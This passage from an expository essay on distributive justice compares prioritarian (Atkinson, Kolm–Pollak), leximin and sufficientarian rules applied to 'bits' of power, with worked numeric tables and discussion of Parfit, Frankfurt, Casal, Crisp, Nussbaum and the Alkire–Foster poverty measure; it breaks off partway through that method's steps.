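with the logarithm of x taking the place of this expression when ε = 1. The parameter ε is greater than zero, and a small gain to someone at level x has the weight x^(−ε). If ε is 1, a small gain at level 2 counts twice as much as the same gain at level 4, and if ε is 2, it counts four times as much. Only the ratio between the levels matters, so multiplying everyone's level by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. Economists call this constant relative inequality aversion.

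The Kolm–Pollak functions, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, are

g(x) = −2^(−ξx),

where ξ is greater than zero. (Economists usually write this with the number e instead of 2, which only rescales the parameter.) For each unit by which a person is better off, the weight of a small gain falls by a factor of 2^ξ. Here only the difference between the levels matters, so adding the same amount to everyone's level would leave the ranking unchanged. This is constant absolute inequality aversion.

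The Atkinson functions work badly when applied directly to bits. Ana has zero bits in A and B, and if ε is 1 or more, g is minus infinity at zero. Both states would then be infinitely bad, and nothing that happened to Ben and Chloe could make one better than the other. The Kolm–Pollak functions don't have this problem, because zero has no special role in them.

The Kolm–Pollak and Atkinson families partly coincide if the first is applied to bits and the second to the number of attainable goals. A person with x bits has n = 2^x attainable goals, so the Kolm–Pollak score −2^(−ξx) equals −n^(−ξ). With ε = 1 + ξ, the Atkinson exponent 1 − ε is −ξ, and the Atkinson function of n is −n^(−ξ)/ξ. This is the Kolm–Pollak score divided by the positive constant ξ, so the sums of the two scores rank distributions identically. This makes sense because giving everyone one more bit doubles everyone's number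 of attainable goals. The exponential form is also the one that Heitzig and Potham derive from their axioms for human power.

### The priority ranking of the five states

Some of the ranking is the same for every concave function of bits. Moving one bit from Ben to Ana turns B, which is (0, 5, 5), into (1, 4, 5), an improvement by Pigou–Dalton. Giving Chloe one more bit then produces C, an improvement by Pareto, so C is better than B. D is better than E because Chloe has more and nobody has less. This leaves A, C and D as candidates for the best state.

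Which state is better depends on how strong the priority to the worse off is. In the table, a smaller sum of 2^(−ξ × bits) means a better state.

| State | Power in bits | Plain sum (higher is better) | ξ = 1 (lower is better) | ξ = 2 (lower is better) | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 9 | 12 | 1.127 | 1.016 | 5 |
| B | 0, 5, 5 | 10 | 1.063 | 1.002 | 4 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 11 | 0.578 | 0.254 | 3 |
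| D | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 0.625 | 0.141 | 1 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 2 |

With ξ = 1, C is the best state. Replacing it with D would raise Ana from one bit to two, lowering the sum by 0.25. But Ben would lose two bits, adding about 0.19, and Chloe would lose three, adding about 0.11, so the losses slightly outweigh the gain. With ξ = 2, Ana's gain lowers the sum by about 0.19 and the two losses together add only about 0.07, so D is the best state. D becomes better than C near ξ = 1.14. A, which has the largest total, is best only if ξ is below about 0.11.

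Even mild priority therefore rules out A. The hard choice is between C and D, where Ana gains one bit only if Ben and Chloe lose five in total.

### Leximin and the difference principle

As ξ grows, the worst-off people increasingly dominate the sum. With ξ = 10, one person with one bit adds as much as 1,024 people with two bits each. In the limit, the ranking becomes leximin, which compares the worst-off person in each state first and breaks ties by the next worst-off. The two lowest levels are 2 in both D and E, and D ranks above E because its third-lowest level is higher. C comes next because its worst-off person has one bit, followed by B and then A, where that person has none. The exponential sums give the same order once ξ is above about 1.52.

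Leximin resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If this means only making the lowest level as high as possible, D and E are tied, and leximin breaks the tie in favor of the state that wastes nothing. But Rawls distributes primary goods, not capability. He also applied the principle to the basic institutions of a society, and only after securing equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Little of his argument for the principle therefore supports applying leximin to bits of power, though the two rules are similar in form.

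Leximin satisfies the Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and separability conditions, so it too avoids the leveling-down objection. But it violates continuity, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters. Darsh and a group of other people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A drug can either keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Because Darsh is the worst off, leximin ranks preventing his headaches from getting slightly worse above curing the others, even if thousands of people would be cured.

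The same thing happens with power. Suppose Ana has two bits and a million other people have nine each. If she could gain a hundredth of a bit by reducing everyone else to 2.02, leximin would count this as an improvement. With ξ = 2, one other person's loss would outweigh her gain about seventy times over. This seems a strong reason to prefer a large but finite ξ to leximin.

### Bits, goals and the scale problem

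Parfit stipulated that each extra unit in his examples would benefit people roughly equally, however well off they were. Without this assumption, he thought, we can't ask whether a given benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Equal sums of money would not meet this condition, and it is doubtful whether equal numbers of bits do.

The plain sum of bits looks neutral between people, since one bit for Ana counts as much as one bit for Chloe. But a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

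log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃ = log₂ (n₁ × n₂ × n₃).

Adding up bits therefore ranks states the same way as multiplying the number of goals each person can attain, which strongly favors those who can attain few. Suppose two people could have either 1 and 512 attainable goals or 16 and 64. The first distribution has more goals in total (513 against 80) but fewer bits (9 against 10), so the sum of bits favors the second, more even one. When capability is measured in goals, the plain sum of bits is already a priority rule, namely the Atkinson sum with ε = 1.

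Calling a rule prioritarian is informative only if the unit is given, because the same rule can favor the worse off when capability is measured in goals and the better off when it is measured in bits. With ε = ½, the Atkinson rule adds up the square roots of people's numbers of goals, so an extra goal counts for more if it goes to someone with few. But an extra bit takes Ana from one goal to two and adds only about 0.41 to the sum, while an extra bit takes Chloe from 256 goals to 512 and adds about 6.63.

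McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, thinks this undermines the usual case for Pigou–Dalton. He distinguishes two ways of measuring welfare. One relies on judgments about which difference is larger, for example that someone prefers one dollar to nothing more strongly than eleven dollars to ten. The other relies on choices between gambles. Evidence suggests that the two measures don't agree, so the same ranking may be utilitarian on one and prioritarian on the other. McCarthy argues that philosophers' intuitions about the principle are unreliable if they have endorsed it without noticing which measure they had in mind.

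Bits have an advantage here, because their definition doesn't depend on any view about distribution. But Heitzig and Potham arrive at the logarithm by requiring that power from independent choices add up, and that requirement doesn't show that going from one goal to two benefits a person as much as going from 256 to 512. The plain sum of bits will seem biased toward Chloe to someone who thinks the first step is the larger benefit, and toward Ana to someone who cares about the number of goals, so setting ξ close to zero still means taking a side.

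### Whether priority is a separate view

Broome takes the problem of measurement further. Any prioritarian score is a sum of g(x). If g(x) itself is called the person's well-being, the prioritarian ranking becomes a plain sum of well-being, and the view looks like utilitarianism under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being has to be plausible independently of the ranking it supports, and that the new measure is rigged to produce the desired result. This reply is sound if such an independent measure exists, but McCarthy doubts that one does. He proposes defining the priority view in terms of risk instead of amounts of welfare, but concludes that the view, so defined, is false.

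Philosophers also dispute whether priority differs from equality. By the Decomposition Theorem, any prioritarian score can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. With ξ = 1, for example, C is as good as a state in which all three people have about 2.38 bits, or 7.13 bits in total. C contains 11 bits, and an egalitarian can treat the difference of 3.87 as the badness of its inequality. The same calculation deducts 0.21 from D's total of 7 and nothing from E's total of 6. The resulting scores of 7.13, 6.79 and 6 rank C, D and E in the same order as the exponential sum does.

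Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, therefore distinguishes a ranking from the reasons for it. He argues that one can favor both equality and separability, and that some egalitarians and prioritarians may share a ranking for different reasons. Those reasons still matter for the leveling-down objection. Both rank D above E, but the egalitarian thinks moving to E is good in one way, because the 0.21 disappears, while the prioritarian sees nothing good in the move.

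In *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) uses separability to distinguish egalitarianism from prioritarianism. He describes two alternatives that prioritarians must think equally good, though egalitarians must think one is better. A coin toss can produce such a pair. Suppose that under the first plan, Ana and Ben both get one bit if the coin lands heads and both get three if it lands tails. Under the second, one of them gets one bit and the other gets three, and the coin decides who gets which. A prioritarian who averages the scores of the possible results finds that both plans are worth g(1) + g(3), where g(x) is the priority-weighted value of one person having x bits. An egalitarian who looks at how people end up prefers the first plan, because it leaves Ana and Ben equal however the coin lands.

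Risk also leads to a separate objection, from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, that priority to the worse off goes wrong when only one person's prospects are at stake. When the results are certain, as in the five states, a person's choices alone may not show whether they are a prioritarian or an egalitarian of the kind that Fleurbaey describes, since either could consistently rank states by the exponential sum.

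### How much priority, and against how many

Parfit admitted that the priority view does not specify how much more the worse off should count. Large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and he thought we must use our judgment about how large is enough. In Nagel's example of the children, the suburb still scores higher under the square root, at 8 against about 7.6 for the city, and the city ranks higher under an Atkinson function only if ε is above about 1.88, so a parent could accept the priority view and still move to the suburb.

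One way to choose ξ is to ask how many people would have to go from one bit to two to make up for one person who goes from one bit to none. In the exponential sum, the answer is 2^ξ. Someone who answers "two" should set ξ at 1 and choose C, and someone who answers "four" should set it at 2 and choose D. The choice switches from C to D at about 2.2 people, and few of us have intuitions that exact. This counts against using the formula to make close decisions automatically, but it is not a reason to adopt a different rule. A pluralist egalitarian must also choose a weight for equality, and the plain sum avoids the choice only by giving the worse off no extra weight.

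A more serious worry is that many small gains can add up to outweigh one grave loss. Suppose Ana has one bit, her only choice, and taking it away would give a tenth bit to each of many people who have nine. With ξ = 1, 512 such people would balance her loss, and 513 would outweigh it. With ξ = 2, it would take more than 262,144 people to outweigh it, which is still fewer than live in many cities. The plain sum does much worse, because two people would outweigh her loss.

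Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit has some protection. If one person falls from one bit to none, gains to k others who start at one bit can't make up for it, however large, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This is because losing the last bit adds 1 − 2^(−ξ) to the sum, while raising another person from one bit to any level takes away at most 2^(−ξ). Gains to one other person therefore can't outweigh Ana's loss of her last bit when ξ = 1, nor can gains to three others when ξ = 2. Heitzig and Potham concede that so much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

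But a right that four people can override is weak. Raising ξ increases the number of people needed to override it, though the number stays finite. Leximin would protect Ana against any number of better-off people, but it protects a worst-off person from losing a hundredth of a bit just as firmly as from losing her only choice. Those who want absolute protection only against the second loss need a rule that distinguishes between losing something trivial and no longer having enough.

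## Sufficiency and the problem of setting a threshold

On the sufficiency view, Ana's only choice deserves special protection because she would not have enough without it, while Chloe can lose one of her hundreds of options and still have plenty. Applying the view requires a threshold for what counts as enough, and most of the debate is about where to set it and how much should depend on it.

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in an essay about money, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He thought that people who complain about inequality are usually troubled that some people have too little, not that some have less than others. Few of us mind that a millionaire has much less than a billionaire. Frankfurt also thought it harmful to care about equality for its own sake, because people then compare their incomes with other people's instead of asking what they need for their own lives.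 Timmer (2021) quotes his definition of enough in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*. Someone has enough money, on this definition, if he is content with what he has, or if it would be reasonable for him to be content. If everyone had enough, Frankfurt wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares of four would kill everyone, while unequal shares can save eight. The example is a good argument against always dividing resources equally, but a weaker one for a threshold of capability. Someone who gets four units dies just like someone who gets none, so saving eight people is also best under the plain sum and the priority view. Four bits of power, unlike four units of the medicine, are useful by themselves,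 because a person with four bits can reliably attain 16 goals.

Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, says that Frankfurt's aim was mainly critical and that he didn't develop his idea into a definite ethics of distribution. Later writers had to work out what the threshold is supposed to do.

### What changes at the threshold

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal split the sufficiency view into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that once people have enough, equality and priority no longer matter. A town council might accept the positive thesis about reading and pay for extra lessons until every child can read, but still care how university places are distributed.

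The positive thesis has wide appeal, including among participants in experiments who are asked to choose a rule. Both claims appear in public policy. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) cites health systems that guarantee basic care to all and leave additional care to private insurance. It also cites a 1973 decision in which the United States Supreme Court allowed unequal school funding while acknowledging that an adequate education is important for every pupil.

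In 2012, Liam Shields proposed a weaker alternative to the negative thesis. According to his shift thesis, our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough, but need not disappear. They may weaken, or a different rule may take over. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it.

*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out that the negative thesis, as Casal defined it, rejects egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning but doesn't exclude an upper limit on what anyone may have. Someone could think that Chloe's 512 goals are too many, for example because they give her too much influence, without thinking that she and Ben should have the same number.

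### Counting people and measuring shortfalls

According to Timmer, giving priority to people below a threshold can mean that benefits to them count for more than benefits to people above it, or that benefits lifting someone over the threshold count for more than other benefits. These meanings can conflict, and they lead to different formulas.

Let t be the threshold and x a person's level. The person's shortfall is t − x if x is below t, and zero otherwise. There are four common ways to rank states:

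- Headcount: the more people at or above t, the better.
- Total shortfall: the smaller the sum of the shortfalls, the better.
- Squared shortfall: the smaller the sum of the squares of the shortfalls, the better.
- Lexical priority below the line: compare shortfalls first, using either of the two sums, and consider what people have above t only to break ties.

The first three are also standard measures of poverty, and the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster extended them to several dimensions. Suppose that five bits, or 32 attainable goals, are enough.

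| State | Power in bits | People with enough | Shortfalls | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 9 | 1 | 5, 2, 0 | 7 | 29 |
| B | 0, 5, 5 | 2 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 5 | 17 |
| D | 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 22 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 |

B ranks first by headcount, because Ben and Chloe both have exactly enough. B and C tie on total shortfall. C ranks first by a wide margin on squared shortfall, because Ana's large shortfall counts for more than several small ones. C also ranks first under lexical priority, because if total shortfall comes first, Chloe's sixth bit breaks the tie.

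In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) study total shortfall and a second rule that compares the largest shortfall first, then the second largest, and so on. The second rule is leximin applied only to people below the line. It ranks D first, then E, C, B and A, the same order as ordinary leximin.

Squared shortfall is close to the priority view. A small gain at level x has a weight of 2 × (5 − x) per bit, which is 10 for Ana in A, 4 for Ben in A, and zero for anyone at or above the five-bit threshold. Below the threshold, the rule therefore gives more weight to gains for the worse off, as the priority view does.

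### Why headcount abandons Ana

Moving one bit from Ben to Ana in B gives (1, 4, 5). This is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle, but headcount ranks the result lower because the number of people with enough falls from two to one. Total shortfall stays at 5. Squared shortfall falls from 25 to 17, in agreement with the principle.

The same thing happens when we move from C to B. Ana loses her only choice, Chloe loses one bit and Ben gains one. The total falls, the worst-off person becomes worse off and the Gini coefficient rises. The move is still an improvement by headcount, because Ben now has enough.

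If an official can help only Ana or Ben, and the rule is to maximize the number of people with at least five bits, the official would help Ben. Raising Ben from four bits to five adds one person to the count, while raising Ana from zero to four adds no one. The rule would even let the official take all four bits from each of a thousand people, leaving them with no choice at all, so that one person could go from 4.9 bits to five.

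Alcantud and colleagues note that the economist John Roemer objected to such large losses for the destitute. They defend the rule by comparing it to medical triage. It isn't absurd to let one person lead a decent life if everyone's life would otherwise be hardly worth living. This defense is most convincing when capability below the line is worth very little, as in Frankfurt's example, and much less convincing when a person with four bits has half as many goals as a person with five.

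Some advocates of sufficiency, including Robert Huseby, therefore reject headcount as a guide to policy. Alcantud and colleagues suggest adding a second rule to break ties. Headcount ranks A and C equally, so the plain sum would put A ahead of C, while the priority view would put C ahead of A. B would still come first under either rule, because the second rule applies only when headcounts are equal.

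### Where to draw the line

Nothing in the example justifies setting the threshold at five bits rather than four or six. The next table lists the best state for each of several thresholds.

| Threshold in bits | Headcount | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D and E | D and E | D and E |
| 3 | A, B and C | C and D | D |
| 4 | B and C | C | C and D |
| 5 | B | B and C | C |
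| 6 | A and C | C | C |
| 9 | A | A | C |

When the five states are ranked by headcount, each comes first, alone or tied, at some threshold, so whoever sets the threshold can largely choose the result. Ranking by squared shortfall is less sensitive to the threshold, and state C comes first at every threshold from five to nine.

Very small changes in the threshold can also change the ranking. If the threshold rises from 5 to 5.01 bits, the number of people in B who have enough drops from two to none, and B goes from best to joint worst. With the threshold at 5 bits, someone with 31 attainable goals (about 4.95 bits) has too little, while someone with 32 has enough. In the count, gaining that one extra goal matters as much as raising Ana from one goal to 32. Critics find it hard to believe that such a small difference can matter so much.

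The shortfall formulas largely avoid this problem. The person with 31 goals has a total shortfall of 0.05 bits and a squared shortfall of 0.002, so which side of the line that person is on makes almost no difference. But lexical priority brings the problem back. If the threshold is one bit, no gain to people who have enough can justify taking Ana's only choice, or even taking a hundredth of a bit from her, because either loss would put her below the line.

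One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that other views face the same problem. A prioritarian must choose a value for ξ, and no fact about the world seems to settle it. That is true, but a small change in ξ changes anyone's weight only slightly. Timmer traces the complaint that sufficientarians fetishize thresholds to the claim that benefits in one range have priority over benefits in another, and notes that John Rawls accepts a similar claim when he puts basic liberties before income. But as Timmer recognizes, Rawls's priority is between different goods. It seems easier to explain why freedom of speech should come before money than why the 32nd option should come before the 33rd.

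Casal's objections don't depend on exactly where the threshold is. A high threshold makes the negative thesis plausible, because people above it have such good lives that inequality among them hardly matters. But few people can reach it, so maximizing the number who do will sacrifice many who can't. A low threshold avoids most of these sacrifices but ignores large inequalities above it. With a threshold of two bits, the view ranks everyone having two bits equally with Chloe having nine while Ana and Ben have two.

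Burdens raise the same difficulty. Suppose that enough is five bits, Ben has seven, Chloe has twenty, and a flood defense will take two bits from someone. According to the negative thesis, it doesn't matter which of them loses the bits, since both will still have enough. Most people would want to ask Chloe first. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

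### Beverly Hills and compassion

Roger Crisp tried to show that the negative thesis is more plausible than it looks. In his Beverly Hills case, someone can give fine wine either to a group of rich people or to a group who are even richer. The priority view implies a reason to favor the first group, since they are worse off, which Crisp thinks is absurd.

A prioritarian can reply that benefits to any of these people matter very little. With ξ = 1, a small gain at nine bits has only 1/512 of the weight it has at zero. But it still has twice the weight of the same gain at ten bits, and Crisp's case compares only the rich with one another. A better reply is that the absurdity may come from the benefit being wine. If the choice is between curing a painful disease in the rich and curing it in the super-rich, it seems less odd to think that the less fortunate have a slightly stronger claim.

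Crisp explained his judgment by imagining an impartial and virtuous spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off but not for people who are merely less rich than their neighbors. The threshold is the level at which this compassion stops. Benefits to people below it have absolute priority over benefits to people above it, unless the benefits are trivial. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger the benefits. Because Crisp gives this extra weight to people who are worse off, his view does not neglect Ana.

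Crisp's view addresses the worry that many small gains could outweigh one grave loss. On the ordinary priority view, giving enough chocolates to people who are well off could outweigh relieving one person's severe pain, but Crisp's view rules this out however many chocolates there are.

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that isolated examples like this one are misleading because trivial losses and benefits add up to significant ones. In any real society, rare diseases and accidents leave some people below the threshold, and helping the hardest cases becomes ever more expensive. If benefits to people above the threshold count for nothing against benefits to people below it, society must eventually divert all other spending to these cases, leaving nobody with more than enough.

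Suppose that Ana is ill and has three bits, Ben has five and Chloe has nine. Treating Ana takes one bit from Chloe for every hundredth of a bit that Ana gains. Absolute priority requires the treatment to continue until Chloe has five bits and Ana has 3.04. The priority view with ξ = 1 would rule out the treatment, because Chloe's loss of four bits counts more than eight times as much as Ana's gain.

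Crisp could call a hundredth of a bit trivial and stop the treatment. But if cheaper treatments could give Ana a hundred such gains, they would add up to a full bit, and dismissing each one as trivial would deny her that bit. Timmer instead allows weighted priority, in which benefits below the line count for more but large enough benefits above it can outweigh them. This avoids Widerquist's result but gives up the absolute protection that made a threshold attractive.

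### Several thresholds

A single threshold would have to separate people in misery from everyone else and also mark the point above which inequality stops mattering, and one level is unlikely to do both. In 2010, Huseby proposed a lower threshold for basic human needs and an upper one for contentment, with extra urgency for people below the lower threshold. Basili and colleagues explain that in a 2020 version, the positive thesis applies only to the lower threshold and the negative thesis only to the upper one.

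Benbaji allows more than two thresholds and gives the greatest priority to the lowest. Between any two thresholds, it doesn't matter on his view who has how much, so the objection to headcount applies again on a smaller scale.

Alcantud and colleagues give a simple rule for two lines, which maximizes the number of people who reach the lower one and breaks ties by the number who reach the upper one. If the lines are at two and five bits, D and E tie for first, because all three people have at least two bits and nobody has five. B and C rank lower because only two people reach the lower line. The rule no longer leaves Ana at zero, but it would let any number of people drop from five bits to two in order to raise one more person from 1.9 bits to two.

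Adding thresholds makes each one less important, but it also means more thresholds to justify. Dumitru (2020), in *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself*, notes that critics also object to views with several thresholds because these views disregard inequalities above the highest one. With enough closely spaced thresholds, each giving priority to people below it, a sufficiency view comes to resemble the priority view. The remaining difference is whether particular thresholds have special moral importance.

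### Principles that force a threshold

Economists have asked which general principles commit a person to a threshold. Alcantud and colleagues measure well-being on a scale with a lowest and a highest level, which we can take to be zero and nine bits. They use four principles:

1. Monotonicity: if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the state is at least as good. This is weaker than the Pareto principle, which requires it to be better.
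2. Separability, which requires the ranking to ignore the levels of people who fare the same in both states.
3. Prioritarian threshold: there is some level such that it is better for everyone to be at that level than for one person to be below it, however high a level all the others share.
4. Absolute individual improvement: if one state is better than another, raising a person to the top level in the first cannot make it worse than the second, whatever that person's level becomes in the second.

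They prove that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies all four if and only if it is a headcount with a single threshold.

The third principle requires at least one such level, but leximin satisfies it at every level. The fourth principle reduces these levels to one. Suppose that 3 and 5 both had this special role. Then (3, 3, 3) would be better than (5, 5, 0). If we raised the last person to 9 in the first state and to 5 in the second, (3, 3, 9) would be at least as good as (5, 5, 5). But if 5 has the special role, (5, 5, 5) is better than (3, 9, 9), which is at least as good as (3, 3, 9). These rankings contradict each other, so there can be only one threshold.

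Few people will accept the fourth principle once they see what it implies. Suppose that Ana and Ben could have (6, 2) or (3, 4), and that we prefer (6, 2) because Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss. If Ana then rises to nine bits in both, the principle requires us to rank (9, 2) at least as high as (9, 4), even though Ana fares the same in both and Ben has twice as many bits in the second. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must reject this ranking. Alcantud and colleagues do not claim that their principles are compelling, and say that anyone who finds one unacceptable should reject the headcount.

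Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive headcounts from separability and symmetry between people, plus a condition they call sufficientarian judgment. This condition applies when everyone starts with the same bundle of goods. If a change to one person's bundle then makes things worse, no further change to another person's bundle can improve the result. Basili and colleagues observe that this condition does not refer to having more or less. A rule that counts the people who have at most a certain amount also satisfies it. An additional monotonicity condition ensures that anyone with more than a sufficient bundle also has enough.

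Basili and colleagues ask whether each person has enough, and allow only the answers yes and no. They show that the answers must come from a threshold if having more never turns a yes into a no, one person's answer doesn't depend on other people's levels, and the same standard applies to everyone. This is nearly obvious for a single quantity like bits. The single threshold follows mainly from allowing only two answers, since with three grades there could be two thresholds.

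Another line of research assumes a threshold from the start. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) ranks populations by people's gains and losses relative to a threshold, after applying a function like the g of the priority view. It compares losses below the threshold first and uses gains above it only to break ties. If g is strictly concave, this lexical ranking satisfies anonymity, Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and separability. Unlike the priority view, it violates continuity, because even the smallest loss below the threshold outweighs any gain above it.

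The same three economists study populations of different sizes in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (2021). A critical level is the level at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. If people below the threshold have priority, the Pareto principle holds and the critical level is constant, then the critical level can't be lower than the threshold. Adding a person below the threshold therefore always makes things worse.

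Researchers still dispute whether the break in continuity is a defect. Basili and colleagues report that Cato and Chung (2026) prefer a form of utilitarianism partly because it has no such break, but reply that the issue disappears when capability comes in separate steps, since every ranking of finitely many levels is continuous in the technical sense. That is correct, but it won't reassure someone who is troubled by the difference between 31 and 32 goals.

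### What could count as enough

Axioms can imply that a threshold exists without determining where it is. Basili and colleagues suggest choosing it by vote. If each voter has a favorite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, simple majority rule with an odd number of voters picks one threshold and gives nobody a reason to misstate a preference. If Ana wants the line at nine bits, Ben at five and Chloe at two, Ben's proposal beats each of the others by two votes to one. Ana gains nothing by asking for twenty. But people can still vote selfishly under this method, so a well-off majority could set the line low to avoid having to help those below it.

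In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* (2015), David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen hold that people have enough when they are free from duress, meaning heavy pressure that hinders success in the central areas of human life. A man who can't leave a dangerous job because he would lose his home is under duress, and a wider choice of films would not relieve it. The account also explains why inequality sometimes matters to sufficientarians. If Chloe's wealth lets her dictate Ben's working hours, her advantage may put him under duress.

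In later work, Nielsen places the threshold where all reasons of justice are fully satisfied. Basili and colleagues object that this makes the negative thesis only trivially true. If any inequality still matters for justice, then by definition people haven't reached the threshold, so we have to settle which inequalities matter before we can say where the threshold is.

Martha Nussbaum bases her thresholds on human dignity. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and asks how much of each a person needs for a life worthy of a human being. She argues that governments must bring everyone up to the threshold in all ten, though each country may set the specific levels through its own political process. She accepts the positive thesis but not the negative one, since she leaves open what justice requires once everyone has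 reached the thresholds.

On Nussbaum's view, a surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another, but a total in bits allows this. With a threshold of five bits, Ben would have enough even if his 32 attainable goals were all films to watch and he could not see a doctor.

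## Applying a rule to several capabilities at once

In State E of the example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have two bits of power, but Ana's might be a choice among four doctors and Chloe's a choice among four schools, with neither able to use the other's options. Whether they are equal depends on what the rule applies to. It can apply to each capability separately, so that health, education, movement and political voice each have their own distribution, or to an index, a single number that combines all of a person's capabilities.

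These two methods can disagree even with two people and two capabilities. Suppose Dana has 8 units of health and 2 of education, while Emil has 2 of health and 8 of education. Each capability is very unequal between them, but each person has 10 units in total. The alternative to this uneven state is an even one, in which both people have 4 units of each capability. The table shows which state is better.

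| Rule | Applied to health and education separately | Applied to each person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Even state | Tie |
| Priority view with ξ = 1 | Even state | Uneven state |
| Sufficiency, if 3 units of each (6 in total) are enough | Even state | Tie |
| Plain sum | Uneven state | Uneven state |

Only the plain sum is sure to give the same answer by both methods, because the order of addition makes no difference. The other rules treat low levels or gaps specially, and these disappear when Dana's health makes up for her education. The strength of the priority also matters. With the square root, a milder form than ξ = 1, the priority view favors the uneven state by either method.

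When applied to each capability separately, the priority view can also favor different people for different goods, since Emil is worse off in health and Dana in education. Hospitals work this way when they treat the sickest patient first, regardless of how the rest of that patient's life is going. If hospitals instead ranked patients by an index that combined several capabilities, a sick professor might have to wait behind a less sick man who can't read. Most people would reject this in an emergency room, though they might accept something like it when a government divides money between regions.

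An index also needs weights. If health counts double, Dana has 18 units and Emil has 12, so their totals are no longer equal. An index can also multiply levels instead of adding them. Since 2010, the United Nations has computed its Human Development Index by multiplying scores for health, education and income and taking the cube root. Multiplying the two levels gives Dana and Emil 16 each in both states. Better health can still make up for low education under multiplication, but less and less as education approaches zero.

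A total in bits is an index too, and its weights come from how many goals each capability makes attainable.

### Whether more of one capability can make up for less of another

Nussbaum rejects this kind of compensation because she regards the ten central capabilities as different in kind. A government that builds excellent schools but denies people the vote still owes them the vote. When a government can't bring everyone up to all ten thresholds, Nussbaum calls the choice tragic, because whatever the government does, some people go without something justice entitles them to.

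A defender of an index can answer that budgets force governments to make trade-offs anyway. A ministry that builds a clinic instead of a school has in effect decided how much schooling the clinic is worth, and refusing to state the weights only hides that decision. Nussbaum can accept that the ministry must choose and still deny that the clinic compensates the children who have no school. But her view, unlike an index, doesn't tell the ministry which to build.

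It also matters who makes the trade. A nurse who takes night shifts may give up some of her health to pay for her children's education. If she could have kept her day job, she chose this combination from her capability set. If the government closes her clinic to pay for a school, it removes a combination she might have preferred. An index of results could record the same loss of health and gain in education in both cases.

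In a 2006 essay on basic capability equality, Arneson objected that "good enough" in each capability is the wrong target. He would instead apply the priority view to how well people's lives go overall. Suppose that 3 units of each capability are enough, that Dana has 10 units of health and 2.9 of education, and that Emil has 3 of each. If each capability is judged separately, Dana has a claim to help and Emil has none, although she has 12.9 units in total and he has 6. Even if the money needed to raise Dana's education to 3 could instead raise Emil to 5 in both capabilities, the target gives no reason to spend it on him.

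How convincing this is depends on what the missing tenth means for Dana. Her claim looks strong if she can't read a contract or a ballot paper, since her good health doesn't help her read them, but weak if she has only missed a few weeks of algebra. A threshold for each capability is therefore easier to defend where it marks a real change in what people can do.

Arneson's alternative requires a measure of how well a whole life is going, and people with different religions and ways of life may never agree on one. Nussbaum means her list to be acceptable to all of them, but its acceptability doesn't help Emil. She could add priority above the thresholds for people like him, but she would then have to decide whether his claim could ever come before Dana's.

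### The Alkire–Foster method

Agencies that measure poverty need a procedure that works with survey data. *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) proposed one that uses two kinds of cutoff. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, illustrates it with four people, here called Farah, Goran, Hana and Ivo. An asterisk marks a deprivation, meaning a level below the cutoff.

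| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Malnourished | Improved sanitation | Deprivation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 700 | 14 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Goran | 300* | 13 | No | No* | 0.5 |
| Hana | 400* | 3* | Yes* | No* | 1 |
| Ivo | 800 | 1* | No | Yes | 0.25 |

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Set a cutoff for each dimension. In the example, these are an income of 500, five years of schooling, not being malnourished, and having improved sanitation.
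2. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each dimension in the example has a weight of ¼.
3. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get that person's deprivation score.
4. Set a poverty cutoff, the score at which someone counts as poor. If it is 0.5, Goran and Hana are poor. Ivo is not, and from this point on the method ignores his lack of schooling.
5. Compute the headcount H, the share of people who are poor: 2/4 = 0.5.
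6. Compute the intensity A, the average score of the poor: (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.
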